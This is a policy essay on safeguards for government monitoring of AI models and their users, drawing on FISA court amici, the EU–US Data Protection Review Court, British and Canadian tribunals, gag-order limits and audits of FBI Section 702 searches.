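The United States set up this court in 2022 to persuade the European Union that Europeans' data would be safe with American companies. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) that the EU's highest court had struck down two earlier transatlantic data agreements, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance did not meet EU standards on privacy and redress.

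A European can complain through a national data protection authority without having to prove that an American agency collected their data. An official at ODNI investigates. If the complainant or the agency asks for a review, three judges of the Data Protection Review Court examine the case and choose a special advocate to argue for the complainant's interests. The advocate sees the secret record and can send the complainant written questions after officials check that the questions reveal nothing classified.

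The complainant never learns whether there was any surveillance. The court's standard answer is that it either found no violation or ordered an appropriate remedy. The court's orders bind the intelligence agencies, but the court is part of the executive branch, and the Attorney General appoints both the judges and the advocates.

| | FISA court amicus | British or Canadian special advocate | Data Protection Review Court special advocate |
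|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Advises the court | Protects the excluded person's interests | Argues for the complainant's interests |
| When the court uses one | New legal questions and Section 702 reviews, unless the court declines | Certain cases with secret evidence | Every complaint that reaches the court |
| Contact with the person affected | None | Free at first, then only with permission | Written questions that officials have checked |
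| Who can appeal | Normally only the government | Either side, on limited grounds | Nobody |

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new agreement in the EU's General Court. He argued, among other things, that the American court was not independent. He sued as a private individual, though he also sits on the board of France's data protection authority (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*).

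The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules on appointing and dismissing the judges give enough protection, since the Attorney General can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. It also held that bulk collection does not need an independent body's approval in advance if a court can review it afterwards.

The General Court judged the agreement as it stood when the European Commission approved it in July 2023. It therefore did not consider President Trump's removal of three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, although the board helps review how the complaints system works. *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) called the agreement politically fragile even after the ruling.

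Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the case appears still to be pending. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he makes four arguments:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the judges do not make them independent.
- An executive regulation cannot create a tribunal "previously established by law", as EU law requires.
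- Bulk collection needs independent approval before it starts.
- The president's power to add to the permitted purposes of bulk collection in secret breaks EU law.

The agreement faces another threat besides the appeal. In *Cos. Should Act Now After US Ruling Reopens EU Data Fight*, Merouço (July 2026) warned of a serious new challenge that did not begin with a privacy case.

The Data Protection Review Court covers only signals intelligence, which is its main limitation for AI monitoring. If the Commerce Department collected a European's chatbot conversations under a safety law, that person probably could not complain to the court. An AI law that reaches foreign users would need to give them a separate complaints procedure.

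### Objections to opposing counsel

Critics worry that appointing opposing counsel causes delay. In the spring 2025 Section 702 review, the government filed on 17 January and the court appointed the amici four days later. They filed their brief on 11 February, the government replied on 20 February, and the court ruled on 18 March, 60 days after the government's first filing. That is quick enough for a yearly programme but far too slow when a model has been stolen. In an emergency, the reviewer should decide first and hear from counsel within days afterwards.

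Each additional person who knows a secret adds to the risk of a leak, though no amicus is publicly known to have leaked one. Judge John Bates, commenting to Congress on behalf of the judiciary in 2014, warned that agencies would be less willing to volunteer damaging facts if an opponent were there to use them. That could happen, but an agency that withheld facts for this reason would breach its existing duty of candour, and the penalty should be severe enough to outweigh the embarrassment of disclosure.

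Some judges think opposing counsel would duplicate their work, because they already question many applications closely. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reported that Boasberg gave the example of asking how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a computer. In routine cases, an amicus might add little. But a judge has to remain neutral and usually has many other cases, while an advocate can spend weeks building the best argument against a broad reading of the law. The FISA court did not hear such an argument when it first approved the bulk phone records programme.

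The hardest objection to answer is that the advocate has no client. Bates pointed out that an advocate who cannot talk to the target or investigate independently will rarely improve the court's knowledge of the facts, and the British and Canadian experience supports him. But he was writing about applications to monitor particular people. A dispute over an AI programme is more likely to involve the accuracy of a classifier or the meaning of a test score, which an advocate can investigate without speaking to any user.

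In the United States, forcing the surveillance court to hear an amicus also raises a constitutional difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* warned that it could interfere with the court's control of its own procedures and conflict with rules on who may appear before federal courts. The 2015 law partly avoids this by letting the court decline to appoint an amicus. The difficulty would be smaller for an administrative board reviewing AI monitoring, since those rules apply to courts.

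Appointments can also become political. In February 2026 Jennifer Daskal, a former Biden administration official, joined the FISA court's list of amici. Fox News reported that Republican lawmakers objected to her connection with that administration's Disinformation Governance Board. An AI law could reduce such disputes by having several courts or professional bodies nominate candidates, as long as neither the monitoring agency nor the developers can choose or veto them.

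### Who needs representation in AI monitoring

Developers can usually speak for themselves because they have money, engineers and experienced lawyers, some of whom could get security clearances. The FISA court's rules already let companies that receive its orders ask it to change or cancel them, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. A reviewer of AI monitoring could hear the developer's cleared lawyers on the secret parts of a case and give the company a summary.

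But developers cannot be relied on to represent their users. Wanting to keep customers' trust gives them a reason to protect privacy, but other interests can outweigh it:

- An agency wants either a model's source code or a year of usage logs. The developer may prefer to give up the logs.
- The agency offers immunity from customers' lawsuits in return for cooperation. The company's risk falls, but the users' privacy is no better protected.
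- The developer's own classifier flagged the users. Arguing that it makes many mistakes would embarrass the company and could invite stricter regulation.
- The government is a large customer or is considering restrictions on the developer's next model. Opposing a request for logs could cost the company far more than agreeing to it.

The conflict can exist even when a company acts in good faith. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised the government prepublication copies of its misuse reports, and it may have thought this was right in any case. But a company negotiating for the return of its main product is poorly placed to ask whether such reports contain too much about individual users.

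Users therefore need their own advocate when an agency asks for conversations or records that could identify them, and so do cloud customers. The advocate cannot claim to know what every user wants, since some would welcome more monitoring of dangerous requests. The law should give the advocate the narrower task of arguing that the agency should collect no more than it needs and act against people only on good evidence.

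The advocate can also learn about users in general without revealing a case. Every year, before reading any applications, the advocate could consult groups such as biology teachers, novelists and security researchers about why they ask models alarming questions, and use their answers to challenge a filter. This works less well when an agency wants to read one person's account, since only that person can explain a particular conversation. The reviewer should then require stronger evidence to make up for the missing explanation.

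#### The need for technical experts

A technical expert may matter as much as a lawyer. Suppose an agency wants to scan 100 million conversations for help with biological weapons, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even at that accuracy, it would flag about 900 dangerous conversations and 100,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the people whose conversations analysts read would have done nothing dangerous.

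A lawyer might accept "99.9% of harmless conversations pass" as reassuring without asking, as an engineer would, how common the dangerous conversations are, how anyone measured the error rates, and whether a second filter could remove most of the false alarms before anyone reads them.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has access to people with technical backgrounds but rarely seems to use them as amici. Four of the ten people on its list, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, have such backgrounds, including in digital forensics and cybersecurity. All four were already eligible in 2024, but none was among the five amici the courts appointed that year.

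Not every case needs all these people:

| What the agency wants | Developer's lawyers | Users' advocate | Technical expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training report or a model test | Yes | Only if it includes users' data | If the parties dispute a test result |
| An announced inspection of a data centre | Yes | If inspectors could open customers' records | Yes |
| A feed of cloud computing records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
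| A programme that scans conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One suspected user's conversations | Only if secrecy allows | Yes | If a classifier flagged the user |

### Powers that make counsel effective

**Automatic notice** means the advocate learns of every relevant application when the agency files it. Without it, the reviewer has to notice a difficult question before anyone can argue about it. AI programme approvals should be few enough for an advocate to read them all. If there are thousands of requests for individual accounts, the advocate could examine a random sample, plus all requests involving journalists, political groups or a new type of classifier.

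The advocate also needs the full file, including evidence that the agency left out of its application. A Canadian case shows why. In 2009 the government was trying to deport Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee it accused of terrorism. The court learned that CSIS, Canada's security service, had not disclosed the results of an informant's lie detector test. Justice Simon Noël then gave the special advocates access to the informant's file, which courts normally keep secret even from them, so they could test the informant's reliability before he eventually ruled against Harkat. In an AI case, the file should include failed tests, earlier versions of the classifier and messages from analysts who disagreed.

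An advocate with the right to call evidence can question the engineer who built a classifier, not just the official who signed the application. The advocate should also be able to request a repeat test and bring in an outside expert. The reviewer can refuse requests that would waste time, but should record the reasons.

**The right to appeal** matters because the government has no reason to appeal an approval. In 2020 the US Senate voted 77–19 for a proposal by Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy that would have expanded the use of amici, given them more access to documents, and let them ask the FISA court to send a legal question to the Court of Review. The court would have had to explain any refusal in writing. The wider bill never became law. A right to request referral would still be a good model for AI monitoring, because American courts might not accept an appeal by a lawyer who has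 no client and has suffered no injury. An appeal by the developer would avoid that problem, but the company may decide not to bring one.

Finally, an advocate needs **staff**. Most of the lawyers on the FISA court's list are partners in private firms, so they have to fit urgent secret cases around other work. The amici in the 2025 review had three weeks to write their brief. A permanent office with two lawyers, two engineers and a secure workspace could keep earlier filings and notice when an agency changes its account. The monitoring agency should not control the office's budget, and the office should bring in outside lawyers for major cases so that its own staff do not become too used to the agency's way of thinking.

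## Telling developers, users and the public, and letting them challenge

An appointed advocate argues for people who don't know that an agency is monitoring them. Once people know, they can argue for themselves, so a monitoring law has to specify what the agency tells them. It needs to do this separately for the developer, the affected users, legislators and the public, because a good reason for keeping something from one of them may not apply to the others.

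| Audience | What the agency can usually tell them | When | Harm that agencies claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The legal basis, the reasons, and how its model scored | Before a demand takes effect, or on arrival for a surprise inspection | The developer could train its model to fail the test, or hide evidence |
| Affected users | That officials read their conversations, and under what power | Once notice would no longer damage an investigation | A suspect could destroy evidence or learn how to avoid a filter |
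| Legislators | Rules, legal interpretations, results and mistakes, with a classified annex if necessary | Before they vote on renewing the power | Someone could leak the annex |
| The public | Rules, legal interpretations and yearly figures | When the agency starts to apply them | Adversaries could learn what the agency can't detect |

An agency can usually publish its rules without exposing an operation. These rules cover which models or accounts it can examine, who decides, how long a review takes and what officials think the law permits. But operational details, such as test questions, the phrases that trigger a filter and the names of suspects, can lose their value once outsiders see them. When a rule occasionally reveals a secret technique, the agency can remove that passage and publish the rest.

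### The framework under Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has kept both the rules and the details of its model reviews secret. De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the reviews. By November 2026 outsiders could answer very little:

- **What makes a model covered?** Sources told Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".
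- **How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The order sets a 30-day limit but does not explain what starts the clock or what follows if officials want longer.
- **Who gets early access, and by what criteria?** De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August, but the government had not published the criteria.
- **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** The order provides no appeal.
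- **What will the public learn, and when?** Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She would also require yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and prompt public notice of any restriction. She thinks classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. That seems right as a general rule, but if testers find a serious flaw in a model already on sale, announcing it immediately could help attackers, so the agency should be able to delay the announcement briefly until the flaw is fixed.

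#### The government's reasons

Officials have given few reasons for this secrecy. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and Tech Policy Press accepts that this keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But that argument does not apply to the framework, which the order did not classify. In August The Next Web quoted an official who said the White House would not "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

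The secrecy may also harm the programme. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Even the companies that officials consulted were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Developers will find it hard to show that officials broke the rules if they don't have a copy of them.

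#### The watchdog's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records with some exceptions. It sued four agencies on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify".

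Protect Democracy also wanted the records quickly, because officials were already applying the framework to new models. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, to hand over the records or justify withholding them.

The government replied on 30 October and withheld everything. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages:

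- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- A draft executive order from May includes a discussion of legal authority. The government withheld it as internal advice.
- The other 28 records tell AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access. The government said that it had derived the names from confidential customer lists.

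Bot Mutiny, writing on 6 November, had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The government's case for withholding the framework looks open to challenge. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August an official indicated that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain some classified passages, but a judge could reasonably ask which is true. The exemption for internal advice also fits a finished document poorly, because courts have long distinguished advice given before a decision from the rules an agency then applies.

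The government has a stronger argument for withholding the legal advice. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion on the FBI's access to phone records. FOIA is therefore an unreliable way to learn what officials think the law allows. An AI monitoring law should require the agency to publish its rules and their legal basis before applying them. The agency could keep the names of trusted partners confidential but publish the criteria for choosing them.

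### Telling legislators

Legislators can receive more information than the public because they can read classified material in secure rooms. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on restricting models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That format would suit most reports on AI monitoring. Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers on 6 October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

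Briefing a committee does not ensure that everyone who votes learns the facts. In 2011 the Justice Department prepared a classified paper on the bulk phone records programme for members of Congress to read before they voted on renewing the law behind it. The House Intelligence Committee did not pass the paper on to other members, so many of them voted without knowing how the government was using the law. A monitoring law should require the agency to offer such a paper to every member directly.

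### Publishing a secret court's opinions

Since 2015 the Director of National Intelligence has had to review every FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security requires withholding a whole opinion, the Attorney General must write an unclassified summary of the interpretation. In 2024 Congress gave officials 180 days to complete each review. But the government had not released the March 2026 opinion on Section 702 by late November.

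The government maintained that this duty did not apply to opinions from before the 2015 law, including many written after the attacks of September 2001. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FISA court to publish its major opinions from those years, arguing that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read them. The court and its Court of Review both held that they had no power to consider the request. The government then argued that the Supreme Court had no power to review their decisions either. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissenting. Separate FOIA requests and lawsuits led the government to release dozens of older opinions with redactions, though it withheld some completely.

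An AI monitoring law can avoid this dispute by covering every interpretation that officials still rely on, whatever its date. The reviewer could also put the legal reasoning for each decision in an opinion for publication, and the names and test results in a secret annex. Judges who write this way save officials from redacting a finished opinion years later.

### When secrecy prevents a lawsuit

People cannot tell from published rules whether an agency has applied those rules to a particular person. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke with foreigners whom the government probably wanted to monitor. Some had started travelling abroad to talk in person.

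The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to sue over a concrete injury that one has suffered or will soon suffer. The majority said their fear was speculative because it assumed that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get the FISA court's approval, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own words among them. It also said the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they could not prove. The government held most of the evidence they lacked.

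The majority answered that others could still challenge the law. Defendants could do so if prosecutors told them that evidence came from the surveillance, and companies could contest the orders they received. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that prosecutors gave defendants this notice, but they had not been doing so when Section 702 surveillance had only led them to other evidence. No defendant received notice about Section 702 until October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

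The ACLU had standing to sue over the bulk collection of phone records because the order Edward Snowden leaked covered its own phone company. Someone who suspects that an agency has read their chatbot conversations would usually have no such document. Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs show a concrete injury, but it can require the agency to notify people, or it can let them complain to a body outside the federal courts.

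#### Yahoo's challenge

A company that receives an order knows about it and can challenge it. In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey orders under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702, arguing that the orders violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The government at one point threatened fines of $250,000 a day.

Yahoo lost in the FISA court and again in the Court of Review, which ruled in August 2008 that the surveillance was lawful. But the Court of Review let the company argue on behalf of its customers, because the statute allowed a provider to contest an order's legality. An AI monitoring law should explicitly give developers the same right.

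Secrecy weakened Yahoo's challenge. The judges saw government documents that Yahoo's lawyers could not read. The court also removed Yahoo's name from the ruling it published in 2009, and the company could not reveal its part in the case until 2013. Until then, its customers could not support the challenge or switch to a company that fought harder.

### A tribunal that checks the files itself

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal investigates complaints about surveillance by the intelligence agencies and other public bodies. People can complain for free and without a lawyer. They do not have to prove that anyone monitored them, though they may have to show that their situation puts them at risk of being monitored. The agencies must give the tribunal the documents it needs.

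If a complaint raises a legal question, the tribunal can hold a public hearing on assumed facts. Both sides argue whether the surveillance would be lawful if it had happened, and the agency neither confirms nor denies that it did. The tribunal then checks the secret files to find out what actually happened.

Amnesty International, the human rights group named in *Clapper*, had much more success in this tribunal. In 2015 it learned that GCHQ had lawfully intercepted its messages but kept them longer than GCHQ's rules allowed. In the same litigation, the tribunal ruled that Britain's arrangements for receiving intercepted messages from the NSA had been unlawful until late 2014, because the public knew too little about the rules. The government corrected this by disclosing a summary of the rules during the case. That summary is a good example of how much an agency can say about its rules without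 naming a target.

Complainants to the tribunal rarely win, and those who lose usually learn only that it made no determination in their favour, which could mean that nobody monitored them or that the monitoring was lawful. The tribunal also depends on agencies to search their records honestly, but MI5 gave false evidence in the case of its agent X. A similar body for AI monitoring should be able to search the agency's systems itself. It should also accept complaints about a type of filter, so that a group of biology teachers could object without each having to show that the filter had flagged them.

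### Delayed notice

Telling a user about an investigation can usually wait until it ends. American judges must arrange notice to the people named in an ordinary wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, but can postpone it for good cause. German law is stricter with intelligence agencies, which need an independent commission's approval to delay notifying the target of an individual order for more than 12 months after the monitoring ends. They can drop notice only if, after five years, the commission unanimously finds that the reasons for secrecy still apply and almost certainly will in future.

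The German rule would work well when an AI monitoring agency reads an identified person's account, but badly when a filter wrongly flags 100,000 anonymised conversations, because the agency would have to identify all those users to notify them. The developer could send the notices instead, since it already knows which accounts the conversations came from. If that would reveal too much about the filter, the agency should at least publish the number of harmless conversations its analysts read.

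### Limits on gag orders

A gag order forbids a company from telling its customers that the government has requested their data. Microsoft sued the US government in 2016 after receiving nearly 2,600 such orders in 18 months, more than two-thirds of them with no end date. It dropped the case the following year, when the Justice Department told prosecutors to seek orders of no more than a year in most cases.

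The rules for national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain customer records without a judge's approval, contain another useful safeguard. A company that objects to being barred from disclosing a letter can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the ban. The company does not have to file a lawsuit itself.

An AI monitoring law could both limit each gag order to 90 days and require a hearing whenever the developer objects. The agency would have to give new reasons for every extension. Even under a gag order, the developer should be free to talk to its lawyers, the reviewer and the users' advocate, and to publish approximate totals of the demands it receives.

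### Protecting a developer that objects

A right to object is of little use to a company if the government can punish it for objecting. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows how far American courts will protect a developer that refuses a government demand, although the dispute was not about monitoring.

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors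 from using them in defence work.

Anthropic could contest this because it knew what the government had done. The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

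On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the second, broader statute, which covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this included training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even without malicious intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also rejected the claim that the procedure was unfair, because the Pentagon had promptly explained the exclusion and let the company respond. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its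 product.

The second designation remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the decision first and justified it later, a common sign of pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

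If the ruling stands, officials could deny contracts to a developer that refuses to let the government test its model, and attribute the denial to the refusal rather than to anything the company said in public. A promise that testing is voluntary would then give the company little protection.

Congress could borrow a rule from the law that protects federal whistleblowers. An employee who is punished soon after reporting wrongdoing can use the timing as evidence of retaliation, and the agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A monitoring law could apply this test whenever the government cancels a developer's contract, restricts its model or refuses it a licence within a year of an objection. To meet this standard, officials would need records from before the objection, or new evidence of danger that an independent tester can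 confirm. The reviewer should be able to suspend the penalty while it decides, unless the delay would put lives at risk.

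## Auditing the programme after approval

Most people never learn that an agency has their data, so an auditor has to check the programme without waiting for complaints. The auditor examines what the agency's staff did with the data after a reviewer approved the monitoring plan.

A reviewer cannot tell from the original application how an agency will later use the records it collects. Suppose a reviewer lets an agency collect cloud providers' records to look for stolen models. A year later, analysts may be using those records, without approval, to see which companies are training new models. They may also search for a named customer without permission, keep records past the deletion date, or pass findings to an immigration office that could not have collected the information itself.

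A programme's purpose can also widen openly. The NSA originally searched Section 702 data for foreign travellers' links to terrorism. In 2024 the FISA court allowed it to search for links to drug trafficking too, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. An auditor can check that the agency asked for permission before making such a change.

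### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What it should contain | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who opened which data, when, and with which tool | Staff without permission, or an unknown tool |
| Query | The exact search terms and filters | Searches for people the rules protect |
| Reason | A written justification and the approver's name | Searches outside the approved purpose |
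| Export | What left the system, who received it, and for what use | Findings sent to the wrong agency |
| Deletion | What the agency deleted and when, including copies | Data kept too long |

Analysts should write down their reason for a search before they run it. Until September 2023, FBI staff who searched Section 702 data for information about an American could write their justification afterwards, as long as they did so before reading any messages. An analyst who has already seen how many results a search produced can more easily think of a reason for it.

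The agency should not hold the only copy of these records, so its systems should immediately send each entry to a server that the reviewer controls and agency staff cannot edit. A common safeguard is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if someone later alters an entry. This method cannot detect a search that the system never recorded.

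The developer or cloud provider should keep its own record of what it sends the agency. If the company's record lists 40,000 conversations and the agency's lists 38,000, the auditor can look for the missing 2,000.

Logs should also outlast the systems that produce them. The FBI could not tell PCLOB how a 2021 software change had affected its searches for foreigners, because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff, and could not reconstruct the data. Since logs name the people analysts searched for, the reviewer should restrict and record auditors' access to the logs.

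### The March 2026 ruling

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court objected to tools that let staff search for Americans without leaving the required records. The ruling is classified, and the public knows about it only from press reports and senators' statements.

The court already knew about an older tool of this kind, a "participants filter" that one of the FBI's main systems had included since 2014. An analyst could search for a foreign target's account, see a list of the people who had exchanged messages with it, and pick one person's messages to read. If that person was an American, this had much the same effect as searching for them by name. But the FBI did not treat this selection as a search, so its system did not log it or require a reason or a supervisor's approval, although Congress made all three compulsory for searches for Americans.

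Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024 while reviewing an FBI field office. In February 2025 they concluded that the filter ran a new, narrower search rather than just sorting the old results, and they had the FBI switch it off. The FBI later changed the filter to log each use and turned it back on.

In its 2026 ruling on other filters, the court reportedly held that narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. It still approved the programme for another year. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing based on newspaper reports, adds that the NSA and CIA used similar tools and that the Justice Department seems to have accepted the FBI's newer tool.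 Neither the audits nor the yearly count included searches made this way.

The agencies have a reasonable defence, at least for the older filter. PCLOB's staff thought it had probably done little harm to privacy, because it nearly always showed analysts messages that their first search had already found. The Justice Department found no sign that anyone had used it for an improper search. But nobody can count how often staff used the filter, so both conclusions are hard to check. A first search might also return thousands of messages that no analyst would read in full, and the filter made it easy to read only one American's messages.

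The 180-day deadline for publishing the ruling or a summary passed on 13 September. Eleven days later, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had published nothing. In July Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, had told senators in writing that he expected to meet the deadline. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the ruling and an explanation by 6 November, but Macon reported in mid-November that the ruling was still secret.

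The Justice Department has reportedly appealed, and no outcome is public. An appeal might explain a delay in publishing the full opinion, but officials could still have published the summary.

### What the official figures count

While the ruling stayed secret, officials cited very high compliance figures. FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that, according to the FISA court itself, the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant", Homeland Security News Wire reported. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling, gave a rate of 98.9%. The government has published several such rates, which measure different things:

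| Rate | What the government measured |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | Searches for Americans that the FBI had identified as such and the Justice Department had reviewed |
| 98.66% | Searches for Americans from April 2024 to April 2025, checked against all the rules |
| 99.3% | The same year's searches, checked only against the standard for when a search is justified |
| 99.1% | A sample of searches from 17 FBI field divisions, checked against the same standard |

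Patel was probably referring to the last figure, which appears in the court's March 2025 opinion. But the court took that number from the government and did not check the searches itself.

These rates exclude searches that the filters left unrecorded. The fact sheet also reports that the Justice Department and the FBI's internal auditors reviewed 100% of searches for Americans, but they could have reviewed only the searches that the FBI had identified.

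The yearly totals are incomplete for the same reason. The FBI reported 57,094 searches for Americans in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Brennan Center argues that the filters make the last two totals too low. The older filter dates from 2014, so earlier totals probably omit some searches too. The Record reported that the FBI also counts a search only once, even if staff run it several times.

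One unusual case can also distort a total. The FBI counted 3,171,012 searches for Americans in the first half of 2021, nearly all from a few large batches in which one user looked for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat. The total for the second half was 223,041.

#### The figure of 278,000

The figure 278,000 also appears often in the debate over Section 702, but writers use it inconsistently. Macon says the FBI ran that many searches in a single year and attributes the figure to the March 2026 ruling. It does not match the official total for any year from 2021 to 2025.

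In the blog post *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step traces the figure to an April 2022 FISA court opinion, unsealed a year later, that reported more than 278,000 improper searches. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia entry, also describes them as searches that broke the rules between 2020 and early 2022. On these accounts, the figure covers violations over more than a year, not all searches in a single year. Both sources are secondary, so anyone relying on the number should confirm it and the exact dates it covers in the 2022 opinion.

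### How much a sample can show

The FBI logs about 20 searches for Americans a day, or roughly 7,000 a year, few enough for auditors to read every one. An agency that monitors AI users might make hundreds of thousands a year, so its auditors would have to take a sample.

Suppose an auditor picks 300 searches at random from the log and finds no violations. If 1% of logged searches broke the rules, the chance of picking 300 clean ones would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* checks with no violations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean checks.

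Even a low rate can hide many violations. In a programme with 200,000 searches a year, 1% is 2,000 improper searches.

A random sample can also miss an analyst who repeatedly breaks the rules. If someone makes 50 improper searches out of 100,000, a sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including any of them. Improper searches do sometimes cluster around one analyst. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of the FBI searches that reviewers checked broke the rules. Without the mistakes of one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, the rate would have been 1.61%. Auditors should therefore also check some searches by each analyst, and every search that concerns a journalist, politician or religious leader.

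Auditors cannot detect unlogged searches by sampling the log. Suppose they check 300 logged searches and find no violations, which suggests that at most 1,000 of the 100,000 searches in the log broke the rules. If a filter also allowed 10,000 unlogged searches without the required approval, as many as 11,000 of the 110,000 total searches, or 10%, could have broken the rules.

The auditor needs a second source to find searches missing from the search log. A database can record every request it receives, whichever tool sent it. If it answered 110,000 requests and the search log lists 100,000, someone has to explain the difference. The "participants" filter sent new searches to the FBI's system, so a comparison like this might have exposed them years before the Justice Department's visit.

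### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Who controls it | What it can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|
| FBI internal auditors | The FBI | Report it to FBI and Justice Department lawyers |
| Justice Department lawyers | The Attorney General | Report it to the FISA court and direct the FBI to fix it |
| Inspector general | Largely independent, but the president can remove the holder | Publish findings and recommend changes |
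| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president appoints members and the Senate confirms them | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister appoints, on senior judges' advice | Inspect, report, and refuse new or renewed warrants |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | The government appoints, after consulting other parties | Report findings and recommend changes |
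| Legislative committees | The legislature | Call witnesses, cut funding, or let the law expire |

Internal auditors usually find mistakes fastest. A seven-person FBI team reviews the log of searches for Americans every week, and Justice Department lawyers then review the searches. But internal auditors tend to share their employer's assumptions. They did not audit the participants filter because the FBI did not count its use as a search.

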